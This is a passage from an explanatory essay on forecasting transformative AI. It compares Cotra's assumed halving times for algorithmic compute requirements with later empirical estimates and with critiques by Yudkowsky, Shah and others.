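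Cotra did not quantify either reason. She started from the halving times in Hernandez and Brown and in Christiano, and lengthened them by judgement. Her halving time is two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, which is 1.5 times as long as 16 months. It is three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors (2.25 times as long) and 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor (about 2.6 times).

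The adjustment looks smaller compared with Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months. Two years is almost exactly in the middle of that range, three years is at the slow end, and only the lifetime anchor falls outside it. A reader who trusts the older survey as much as the ImageNet result could reach two years without either of Cotra's reasons. Both reasons apply to every anchor, so the differences between anchors need a separate explanation.

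There are also arguments for a halving time shorter than 16 months. Cotra's first reason assumes that direct optimisation produced the 44-fold gain, but Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet was the only network in their comparison whose designers had heavily optimised it for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Developers generally tune a network for its final accuracy, not for how quickly it learns early in training. Hernandez and Brown also suggest that efficiency often improves faster before anyone has reached a capability than afterwards. Cotra's model estimates the compute needed for a capability that nobody has reached, so if they are right, even the unadjusted 16 months could be too long.

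Some forecasters at the time made no downward adjustment. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a blog post with projections for 2030, extends the 16-month trend to machine learning in general. This gives a gain of about 160-fold by the end of the decade, and the post settles on a range of 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Cotra's halving times give between 7-fold and 32-fold over ten years. One reader objected that speeding up a solved task is much easier than solving a new one, and that such savings may not carry over. The post's author was persuaded to put less weight on algorithmic progress and later added a note saying so.

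Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into trends in algorithmic progress, and that she had thought about it the least of the model's four main components. She saw "massive room for judgment" in whether to lengthen the halving times and by how much. She expected many readers to change her numbers, and thought some would find it more reasonable to shorten the halving times.

Cotra had little other evidence to use. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later defended her, arguing that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind when she did the analysis. That is nearly right, since the alternative was Grace's survey, which barely covered deep learning. Cotra also said she had not searched the literature systematically and might have missed other work.

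## How fast have compute requirements fallen in later measurements?

Since 2020, researchers have estimated that compute requirements halve roughly every 2 to 9 months, compared with every 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's model. These estimates are very uncertain, and the fastest ones measure how quickly developers match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. Still, even the slowest central estimate is more than twice as fast as Cotra's fastest rate.

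### Image classifiers at every level of accuracy

Hernandez and Brown measured progress at AlexNet's accuracy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the measured rate depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. Progress looks faster at harder targets, because early networks could have reached an easy target with a little more compute but might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one. In the formula they fitted, the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 5.4 months at 84% and under a month at 88%, which was about the limit of what networks could do at the time without extra training data.

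To avoid choosing a target, they fitted one formula to networks of all accuracies. They started from a collection of 124 networks that researchers had tested on ImageNet, and took the accuracy and compute of each from its original paper instead of retraining it. The formula is

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a log scale. For compute, the fit gave

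C = 0.889 + 0.154 × ln(compute) + 0.159 × (year − 2012)

with compute in multiples of AlexNet's. The last term represents algorithmic progress, because it lets a newer network beat an older one that used the same compute. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107, to C, while each year adds 0.159. A year of better algorithms is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute, which makes the halving time about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and report the average, 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

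This central estimate is about 0.4 OOM a year, compared with 0.15 for Cotra's fastest anchors. The interval is just wide enough to include her two-year halving time, but not her slower ones. Erdil and Besiroglu had to assume a constant rate because they had too few networks, most of them recent, to tell whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to models that predict text. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 of the models had all the information the analysis needed. They scored models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank, an older standard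 collection.

Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as developers train larger models on more text:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. Both terms shrink as the model and the training set grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a billion parameters count for more in a 2023 model than in a 2015 model.

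The fit separates the effect of better algorithms from the effect of scale. Models of different sizes from the same year show how much extra parameters and data reduce the loss. Models of the same size from different years should have the same loss under the original law, so the fit attributes any improvement in the newer ones to algorithmic progress. Real data contain few such clean pairs, so the fit estimates both effects at once from all the models. It can tell them apart only because researchers train models of many sizes each year, which keeps compute from rising in perfect step with time.

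Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so savings in parameters and savings in data multiply. If T(N) and T(D) are the halving times for each, the halving time for compute is

T = 1 / (1/T(N) + 1/T(D))

For example, if the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the data every 12 months, the compute would halve every eight months.

The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each one on models they had left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Whitfill later found a bug in the code, but it changed the numbers little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by a co-author of the study, uses updated data to give a new interval in which requirements fall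 between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, or halve every two to 20 months or so. Even at 20 months, compute requirements would fall slightly faster than under any of Cotra's anchors.

The study covers pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step, so overall progress may have been faster. But it counts better training data as algorithmic progress, because the fit cannot separate the effect of cleaner text from the effect of using the same text better.

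Naively extrapolating the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are cautious about this number because no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They estimate that physical compute, which grew about a million-fold in the same years, explains 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance.

They also measured how much of the gain came from the Transformer. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, meaning that developers would need about 7.2 times as much compute to get the same improvement without it. That is about a fifth of the progress since 2014 on a log scale, or nearly two years' worth. This supports Cotra's use of a smooth curve, since even the most important idea of the period accounts for a minority of the gains. The support is weaker at the top of the interval, where the Transformer's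 share would be nearly two-fifths.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Low loss on Wikipedia articles is some way from the skills people want from AI, and tests of those skills tend to become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They fitted the formula

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

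to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each a family of four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among models that were the most capable when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers would get the same gain from using about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the compute needed for a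 given capability halved every 4.6 months.

The result is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. If added compute raises capability by less, algorithms must account for more of the observed improvement.

| Model family | k | Gain a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The study's headline range of 1 to 50-fold goes from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result than of the others but had no strong reason to leave it out.

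They also tried other methods on the same data. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, the gain fell to 2.7-fold a year (1.1 to 6.5). They expect this to be too low, because newer models use more compute and also have better algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20-fold (7 to 40). When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was nine-fold (3 to 40). The main estimate of six-fold is better read as the middle of a range, since defensible methods gave estimates from below 3-fold to 20-fold.

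*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (late 2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers estimated how fast task length grows with compute, subtracted the part of the trend that growing compute explains, and were left with a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, including improvements after pre-training. They urge caution because they estimated the relation between compute and task length from only two model families.

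*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies, it estimates algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, treats this estimate as one of three independent sources that agree almost exactly. The other two are the eight-month halving time of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and a figure of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price estimate concerns the cost of running a finished model, which can fall without any change in the compute needed to train one.

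### Catching up with an earlier model

The fastest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher estimated that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. He set capability thresholds five points apart and, for each one, kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. A straight line fitted to these models on a log scale gives the yearly fall in training compute.

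The slopes range from 8.6-fold a year at a score of 20, based on eight record-holders over more than two years, to about 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45, based on six record-holders within seven months. The median across all twelve thresholds is 1.21 OOM a year, or 16-fold. Scher's weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, is 1.76 OOM a year, or 57-fold. Without the threshold of 45, it would be about 1.4 OOM, or 25-fold.

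Ho, Denain and colleagues tried nearly the same method as a check on their own and found a median gain of about 10-fold a year, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold. They consider this check unreliable. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

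Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model, which researchers can measure directly. Frontier progress is how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match today's best model. Nobody trains that model with the old methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from a scaling law. The two measures can differ, as Anson Ho points out in a blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024).

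Catch-up is probably faster for several reasons. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Later developers also know that the goal is reachable, and sometimes how the first developer reached it. The first developer to reach a new level may also have used far more compute than necessary, which makes the later fall look steep.

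In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader suspected that this last effect explained most of the result. Two of the starting points, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were reputed to make up for weak algorithms with a great deal of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The reader withdrew the claim but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and partly because newer reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Scher's own forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

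Cotra's model is about the first transformative system, whose developers will have no earlier one to distil from, so frontier estimates are the better comparison for her halving times. Catch-up estimates matter more for how soon other developers could build a second such system. The two are hard to separate in practice because companies disclose little about their training. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they believed to be distilled, but some frontier models may have learned partly from a larger one.

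### Selection bias

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula that assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could skew the result, because some developers have better algorithms than others. Developers also choose the size of a training run after seeing in smaller experiments how good their algorithms are. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how algorithm quality affects that choice.

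Whitfill finds it plausible that the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low, and also that it is too high. If the companies with the best algorithms also train on the most data, their models do better for both reasons, but the fit includes only the amount of data and attributes the whole advantage to it. This overstates the value of data and leaves less of the improvement to be explained by algorithmic progress over time, so the estimate is too low. If a company with excellent algorithms instead stops at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, the fit understates the value of data and the estimate is too high.

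He simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from the language model study and a simplified version of the formula in which only data matter. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, which is a halving time of about 18 months. When better algorithms went with larger datasets, at a correlation of 0.5, the fit gave 16.5% a year, or a halving time of about four years. At a correlation of −0.5, it gave 93% a year, or about nine months. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

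Whitfill also gives a reason to think the real estimate is too high. Researchers who varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed found an exponent (β in the scaling law) of about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months, and Cotra's rates would all be too optimistic.

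He calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Epoch AI's review nevertheless describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

There is some evidence against a correction that large. The two newer studies, by Ho, Denain and colleagues and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, measure the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe, so differences in algorithms cannot distort the measurement. They still found gains of 6-fold and 3.5-fold a year, though from very few families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Epoch AI's review derives a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from this comparison, whereas a halving time of six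 years would give less than 2-fold over the five years.

The compute budgets of notable models have also grown about 4.1-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that, in data like these, a single innovation that helps more at larger scale would therefore look the same as a steady stream of discoveries.

### The estimates in the same units

In its 2026 review, Epoch AI puts progress at about 10-fold a year, including improvements after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is a judgement based mostly on the studies above, so it adds little independent evidence. Those studies are not fully independent of one another either, because Epoch AI researchers wrote several of them, and the catch-up and task-length estimates both use Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

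If the compute requirement had halved every 8.4 months since 2020, it would have fallen by about 2.1 OOM by 2025, compared with 0.75 OOM for Cotra's fastest anchors. Part of this gap exists because she deliberately lengthened the halving time she started from. Lengthening 8.4 months in the same proportions would give halving times of about 13 to 22 months, which would still mean faster progress for every anchor than she assumed.

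The table lists the central estimates from slowest to fastest. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise, and the interval for task length is from Epoch AI.

| Source | What it measures | Halving time | Factor a year | OOM a year | Interval (factor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | Assumption for TAI | 3.5 years | 1.2× | 0.09 | none |
| Cotra, short-horizon and genome anchors | Assumption for TAI | 3 years | 1.3× | 0.10 | none |
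| Cotra, other three anchors | Assumption for TAI | 2 years | 1.4× | 0.15 | none |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7× | 0.23 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, all accuracies | 9 months | 2.5× | 0.40 | 1.4–10× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, pre-training only | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 0.43 | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 6.6 months | 3.5× | 0.54 | 2–40× |
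| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 4.6 months | 6× | 0.78 | 1–50× (across families) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 3.6 months | 10× | 1.0 | 2–50× (80%) |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up | 3 months | 16× | 1.2 | 2–200× (80%, for a forecast of 20×) |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up | 2 months | 57× | 1.8 | same forecast |

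## Do gains measured on benchmarks carry over to transformative AI?

Gains measured on benchmarks probably carry over to TAI in part, but nobody knows how much, and the benchmark rate could be too high or too low for TAI. The studies above estimate how fast the compute needed to match an existing model, or a score on an existing test, has fallen. Cotra needs the rate for a capability that no model has yet. She can use the measured rate only if a better algorithm cuts compute requirements by about the same factor on every task and at every scale. This does not seem to hold for the Transformer, the most important new design of the past decade. In experiments, its advantage over the older design grew as the target got harder and as the models used more compute.

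### Harder targets show bigger gains

The same new software can look like a modest improvement on an easy target and a very large one on a hard target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fit for image classifiers, compute requirements halved much faster at higher levels of accuracy.

Chess is another example. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, with the modern program Stockfish 8. Scott Alexander reprints the result in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report. Christiano estimates that modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about 50 times less compute. Over 20 years, that is one halving every three and a half years, the same as the slowest rate in Cotra's model. But he thinks software matters far more if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because extra compute cannot bring the old programs up to that level.

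Christiano counted the compute a program uses while playing, so chess is only an analogy for training. Language models allow a more direct comparison. Before the Transformer, the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured loss, which is lower when predictions are better, as the amount above 1.9, their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

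The gap widens because the two designs benefit differently from extra compute. For each of them the loss follows a power law,

loss = a / compute^α

where a is a constant and a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues report an α of 0.093 for Transformers. At that value, going from a loss of 3.4 to 2.5 takes a Transformer about 27 times as much compute, since 1.36^(1/0.093) is about 27. It must take an LSTM about 100 times as much for the gap to grow from 7.9 to 29, which implies an α of about 0.067. If the two exponents were equal, the LSTM would need the same multiple of the Transformer's compute at every target, and a single number would describe the gain.

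Some comparisons show no such effect. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time at two different levels of accuracy, possibly because all their networks belonged to the same broad family of image classifiers. The effect seems to appear when a new design scales better than the old one, and to appear less when researchers refine an existing design.

Cotra assumed slower progress than the measured rate because researchers cannot tune their methods directly on TAI, and because TAI may need several abilities that improve separately. The difficulty effect suggests a faster rate instead, because TAI is harder than any target in these studies. A new design that scales better could reduce the compute needed for TAI by much more than it reduces the compute needed to match an old benchmark score.

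Both corrections could be right, because Cotra's reasons concern how many improvements carry over to TAI, and the difficulty effect concerns how much each of those improvements reduces the compute needed. Suppose the compute needed for a benchmark halves every eight months and only a third of this progress, measured in OOM, helps with TAI. The halving time for TAI is then two years, which is Cotra's fastest rate. If each improvement that carries over reduces compute by twice as many OOM for TAI as for the benchmark, the halving time is one year. Nobody has measured what share of progress carries over or how much more each improvement helps on a harder target.

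Cotra's model includes a weak version of the difficulty effect, since the compute requirement falls fastest for the most demanding anchors. However, the rate for each anchor stays the same whatever kind of improvement researchers find.

### Two changes that account for most of the measured gain

The fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not show which changes were responsible for their 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues tried to add up the changes one by one. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which previous researchers had treated as a single number for each change. In the new version it is a function f(C), defined so that

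the new algorithm with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old algorithm with compute C.

For example, if a Transformer trained with 1e20 FLOP does as well as an LSTM trained with 1e22, the gain at 1e22 FLOP is 100. If the gain f(C) is the same for every C, the new algorithm multiplies effective compute by a constant, which is how Cotra's model treats progress. If f(C) grows with C, the gain measured in a small training run understates the gain in a large one.

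In the first set of experiments, the researchers estimated a simple compute multiplier for each improvement. They swapped one modern component of a small Transformer at a time for its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, the encoding of word positions, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Estimates that multiply the published gains of separate papers are therefore likely to be too high.

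They then trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see whether the gains grew with compute. A Transformer without its post-2017 components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those components behave like fixed multipliers. The LSTM improved much more slowly, which produced the widening gap described above. The researchers extended the fitted curves to the larger training runs of 2017 and estimated the Transformer's gain at about 77-fold. They call this slightly larger than the earlier estimates they cite, which are 60-fold and, at around 1e19 FLOP, 20- to 50-fold.

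The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured larger models, with relatively little extra text. In 2022, a DeepMind team used the language model Chinchilla to show that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change by assuming that the Chinchilla rule is correct and that developers had previously followed Kaplan's. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested but increasingly different results in larger runs. It is unclear which rule the developers of many older models used, so the calculation shows how large the gain could have been.

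These are the estimated gains over an LSTM at 1.3e22 FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model. The shares are on a log scale.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The last row of changes includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The researchers scaled down all the smaller gains because of the overlap.

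The total is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, which halves compute requirements every 11 months. It is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The gap is far larger for small models. At around 1e15 FLOP the measured gain was 7.9-fold, and generous allowances for better data, mixture-of-experts models and better tokenization raise it to only about 76-fold.

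The weak point is the extrapolation, because the fitted curves start at 1e16 FLOP and the estimate for 2023 is about six orders of magnitude higher. Over that distance, a small error in an exponent becomes a large one, and the LSTM's exponent is less certain than the Transformer's. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers. Better settings for the LSTM could shrink its gap with the Transformer. Similarly, researchers long thought that the optimiser SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

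If the result is roughly right, the rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage keeps widening, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

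Cotra measures progress from the algorithms of 2020, when developers already used Transformers, so the first and largest gain in the table had already happened. The other two gains multiply to about 9.6-fold. If all of that came in the six years from 2017 to 2023, the halving time is about 22 months, close to the two years Cotra chose for her fastest anchors. Better data might contribute up to another threefold, and better ways of splitting text about 1.7-fold, although the researchers consider both figures highly uncertain. Including both shortens the halving time to about 13 months.

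This calculation makes Cotra's rates look much more accurate than the measurements in the previous section do, but other evidence with a 2020 baseline points to faster progress. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b and found a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. That figure includes improvements after pre-training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not study. Their study also stopped at 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason at length.

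Whether Cotra's rates are too slow depends largely on how often researchers will find another design like the Transformer. The Transformer's 352-fold gain alone, spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, comes to about 0.23 OOM a year, compared with 0.15 for her fastest anchors. Her rates are too slow if the next thirty years bring several changes of that kind, but could be about right if they bring only refinements. One transition in eleven years is very little evidence about which will happen.

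Such changes could also be harder to find, because an algorithm that helps only in large runs may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small experiments researchers use to choose between ideas. This strengthens Cotra's first reason for assuming progress slower than the measured rate, because small tests may miss the ideas that would help a transformative model most.

### Could old methods with 50 times the compute match new ones?

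If algorithmic progress were a simple multiplier, an old method with enough extra compute would match a new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in late 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he applied Cotra's halving time of two to three years to the past. That rate implies that methods from before 2017 could reach the level of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that methods from 2006 could reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

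He expected readers to find this absurd. In 2006, researchers were only starting to find ways of training networks with more than a few layers.

The table sets his figures beside those for a halving time of 16 months and beside what other researchers have estimated.

| Old methods, newer result | Yudkowsky's figure | With a 16-month halving time | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with methods from before 2017 | about 2× | about 3× | about 77× for an LSTM at 2017 compute |
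| Professional-level Go with methods from 2006 | 8–16× | 100–200× | 1,000× or more, even with methods from 2013 |
| Any deep learning result of 2021 with methods from 2006 | about 50× | about 2,400× | none |

The third column matters because Yudkowsky used the wrong rate for this test. He used a halving time of two to three years, which is Cotra's estimate for TAI after she slowed the measured rate. GPT-2 and AlphaGo are closer to the benchmarks behind the original 16 months, and at that rate the methods of 2006 would need about 2,400 times as much compute, which is less obviously absurd. But the faster rate barely helps with GPT-2, because two years of progress is still only a factor of three, and the LSTM experiments suggest a gap about 25 times larger. A steady rate cannot describe a period in which a new design changes how performance grows with compute.

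For some old methods there may be no multiplier, because a compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method can eventually reach the target. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any reasonable amount of extra compute would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3, or let alpha-beta pruning, the search method of classic chess programs, match AlphaGo. If 2020 algorithms cannot reach TAI, an estimate of the FLOP they would need could be meaningless.

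Kosoy was replying to Carl Shulman, a researcher who had defended forecasts that rely mainly on compute. In the exchange, which *Biological Anchors* reprints, Shulman observes that compute for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour for AI has grown by only a few. He thinks hardware explains more of the progress than labour does, on plausible ways of dividing the credit. More compute also helps indirectly, because it lets researchers run more experiments and develop methods that work only at large scale. In his view, forecasters should use compute, labour and time, but focus most on the largest source of change.

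Shulman accepts that two series rising together cannot show which of them caused the progress. He relies on other evidence, such as experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware, and studies of sudden changes in the supply of computing power. Christiano's chess comparison is evidence of this kind. In 1995, modern software would have cut the cost of the winning program's compute by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000.

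Another participant, Mark Xu, explained how old methods can fail so badly even if hardware drives progress. In his account, every algorithm works well within some range of compute, and extra compute beyond that range adds little. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range, but its own range extends much further, and this is its main advantage. So the fact that nobody can reproduce GPT-2 with the methods of 2006 doesn't show that researchers found the newer methods independently of hardware. They may have found them because computers had become powerful enough to make them worth looking for.

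Xu cited early graphs of LSTMs and Transformers as support, and Gundlach and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully. Their results support his claim that new designs bring gains at larger scale, but not his claim that researchers reliably find the right design once the compute is there. The chess programmer's position counts against the second claim. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, noted that modern Stockfish beats historical programs on the same old hardware, as long as the computer has enough memory to load it. Better software was therefore possible on those machines years before anyone wrote it. Steiner thinks software advances could still change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

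Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied on its behalf. He agreed that researchers might be using very different methods by the time they build TAI, but thought Yudkowsky was too confident about this. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been one of the main contenders for much longer. He suggested that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. He would not bet on a new paradigm dominating by 2040, or on the first human-level AI running software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain.

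He also repeated Cotra's point that a route needing less compute than scaling up the methods of 2020 would only bring TAI sooner. This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new paradigms, but it defends the forecast as an upper bound on the date, whereas she treats the median as a central estimate. It also depends on scaling up those methods working at all, which Kosoy questions.

Yudkowsky thinks estimates of the compute requirement are predictably too high, because knowledge mostly accumulates and researchers look for the most efficient way to reach their goal. He therefore expects the requirement to keep falling below what seems necessary today. For example, he thought the 2006 estimate of about 1e43 FLOP for repeating evolution was certain to be too high, although he did not know which better method would replace it.

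The strongest reply to this, in *Biological Anchors*, is that a new paradigm can also need more compute than the old one. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by about 2010, when he thought a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power. His hardware forecast was nearly right, but his date was too early because the field turned to methods whose training takes far more compute than he had allowed for. Even so, Alexander reads Yudkowsky as expecting new paradigms to save compute on balance, by moving training away from blind search and towards the efficiency of a child's learning. That is plausible, but it gives no rate that a forecaster could enter in the spreadsheet.

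### Which year's algorithms do the anchors describe?

Cotra starts the fall in compute requirements from 2020 because the anchors are supposed to describe what training would take with 2020 algorithms. But an estimate of the human brain's computing speed contains no information about the state of machine learning in 2020 or any other year.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, argued that a forecaster who assumes a transformative model needs the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second would have reached the same number in 1980. If that number applied to 1980 algorithms then and applies to 2020 algorithms now, there was no algorithmic progress in those forty years. But at a halving time of two years, the requirement should have halved 20 times, a fall of about 6 orders of magnitude.

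Shah thought Cotra had avoided this trap because she does not use the brain's speed directly. She asks how much less efficient a 2020 model is than a brain, and two kinds of evidence led her to a factor of ten. First, Christiano compared human inventions with their counterparts in nature and found that the inventions were typically 2 to 3 OOM less energy-efficient. Second, Cotra compared AI models with animals. DeepMind's AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. She considered GPT-3 more sophisticated than a bee. She then lowered the penalty for inefficiency because a transformative model needs only some of the skills that evolution gave us, and widened the distribution to reflect her uncertainty.

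Shah's defence was that a similar analysis done in the past would presumably have given a larger penalty, so the estimate does change over time. David Schneider-Joseph questioned this in a 2026 comment on Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander reprinted the comment in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed the point. Schneider-Joseph noted that the comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of Nvidia's V100 chip. Most of them have little to do with machine learning algorithms, and he thought they would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

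Alexander gives a partial counterexample in *Biological Anchors*, noting that solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades ago and might be better than nature a few decades from now. So the comparisons do change with time, as Shah supposed, but they change at the speed of solar engineering or kidney medicine. There is no reason why that speed should match progress in training neural networks, so a falling penalty does not show which year's algorithms the penalty describes.

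The comparisons with animals depend on AI models from around 2020, so no one could have made them in 2000. They are also the most subjective evidence. Alexander questioned the basis for calling AlphaStar and a bee equally impressive, since one plays a video game and the other stings people.

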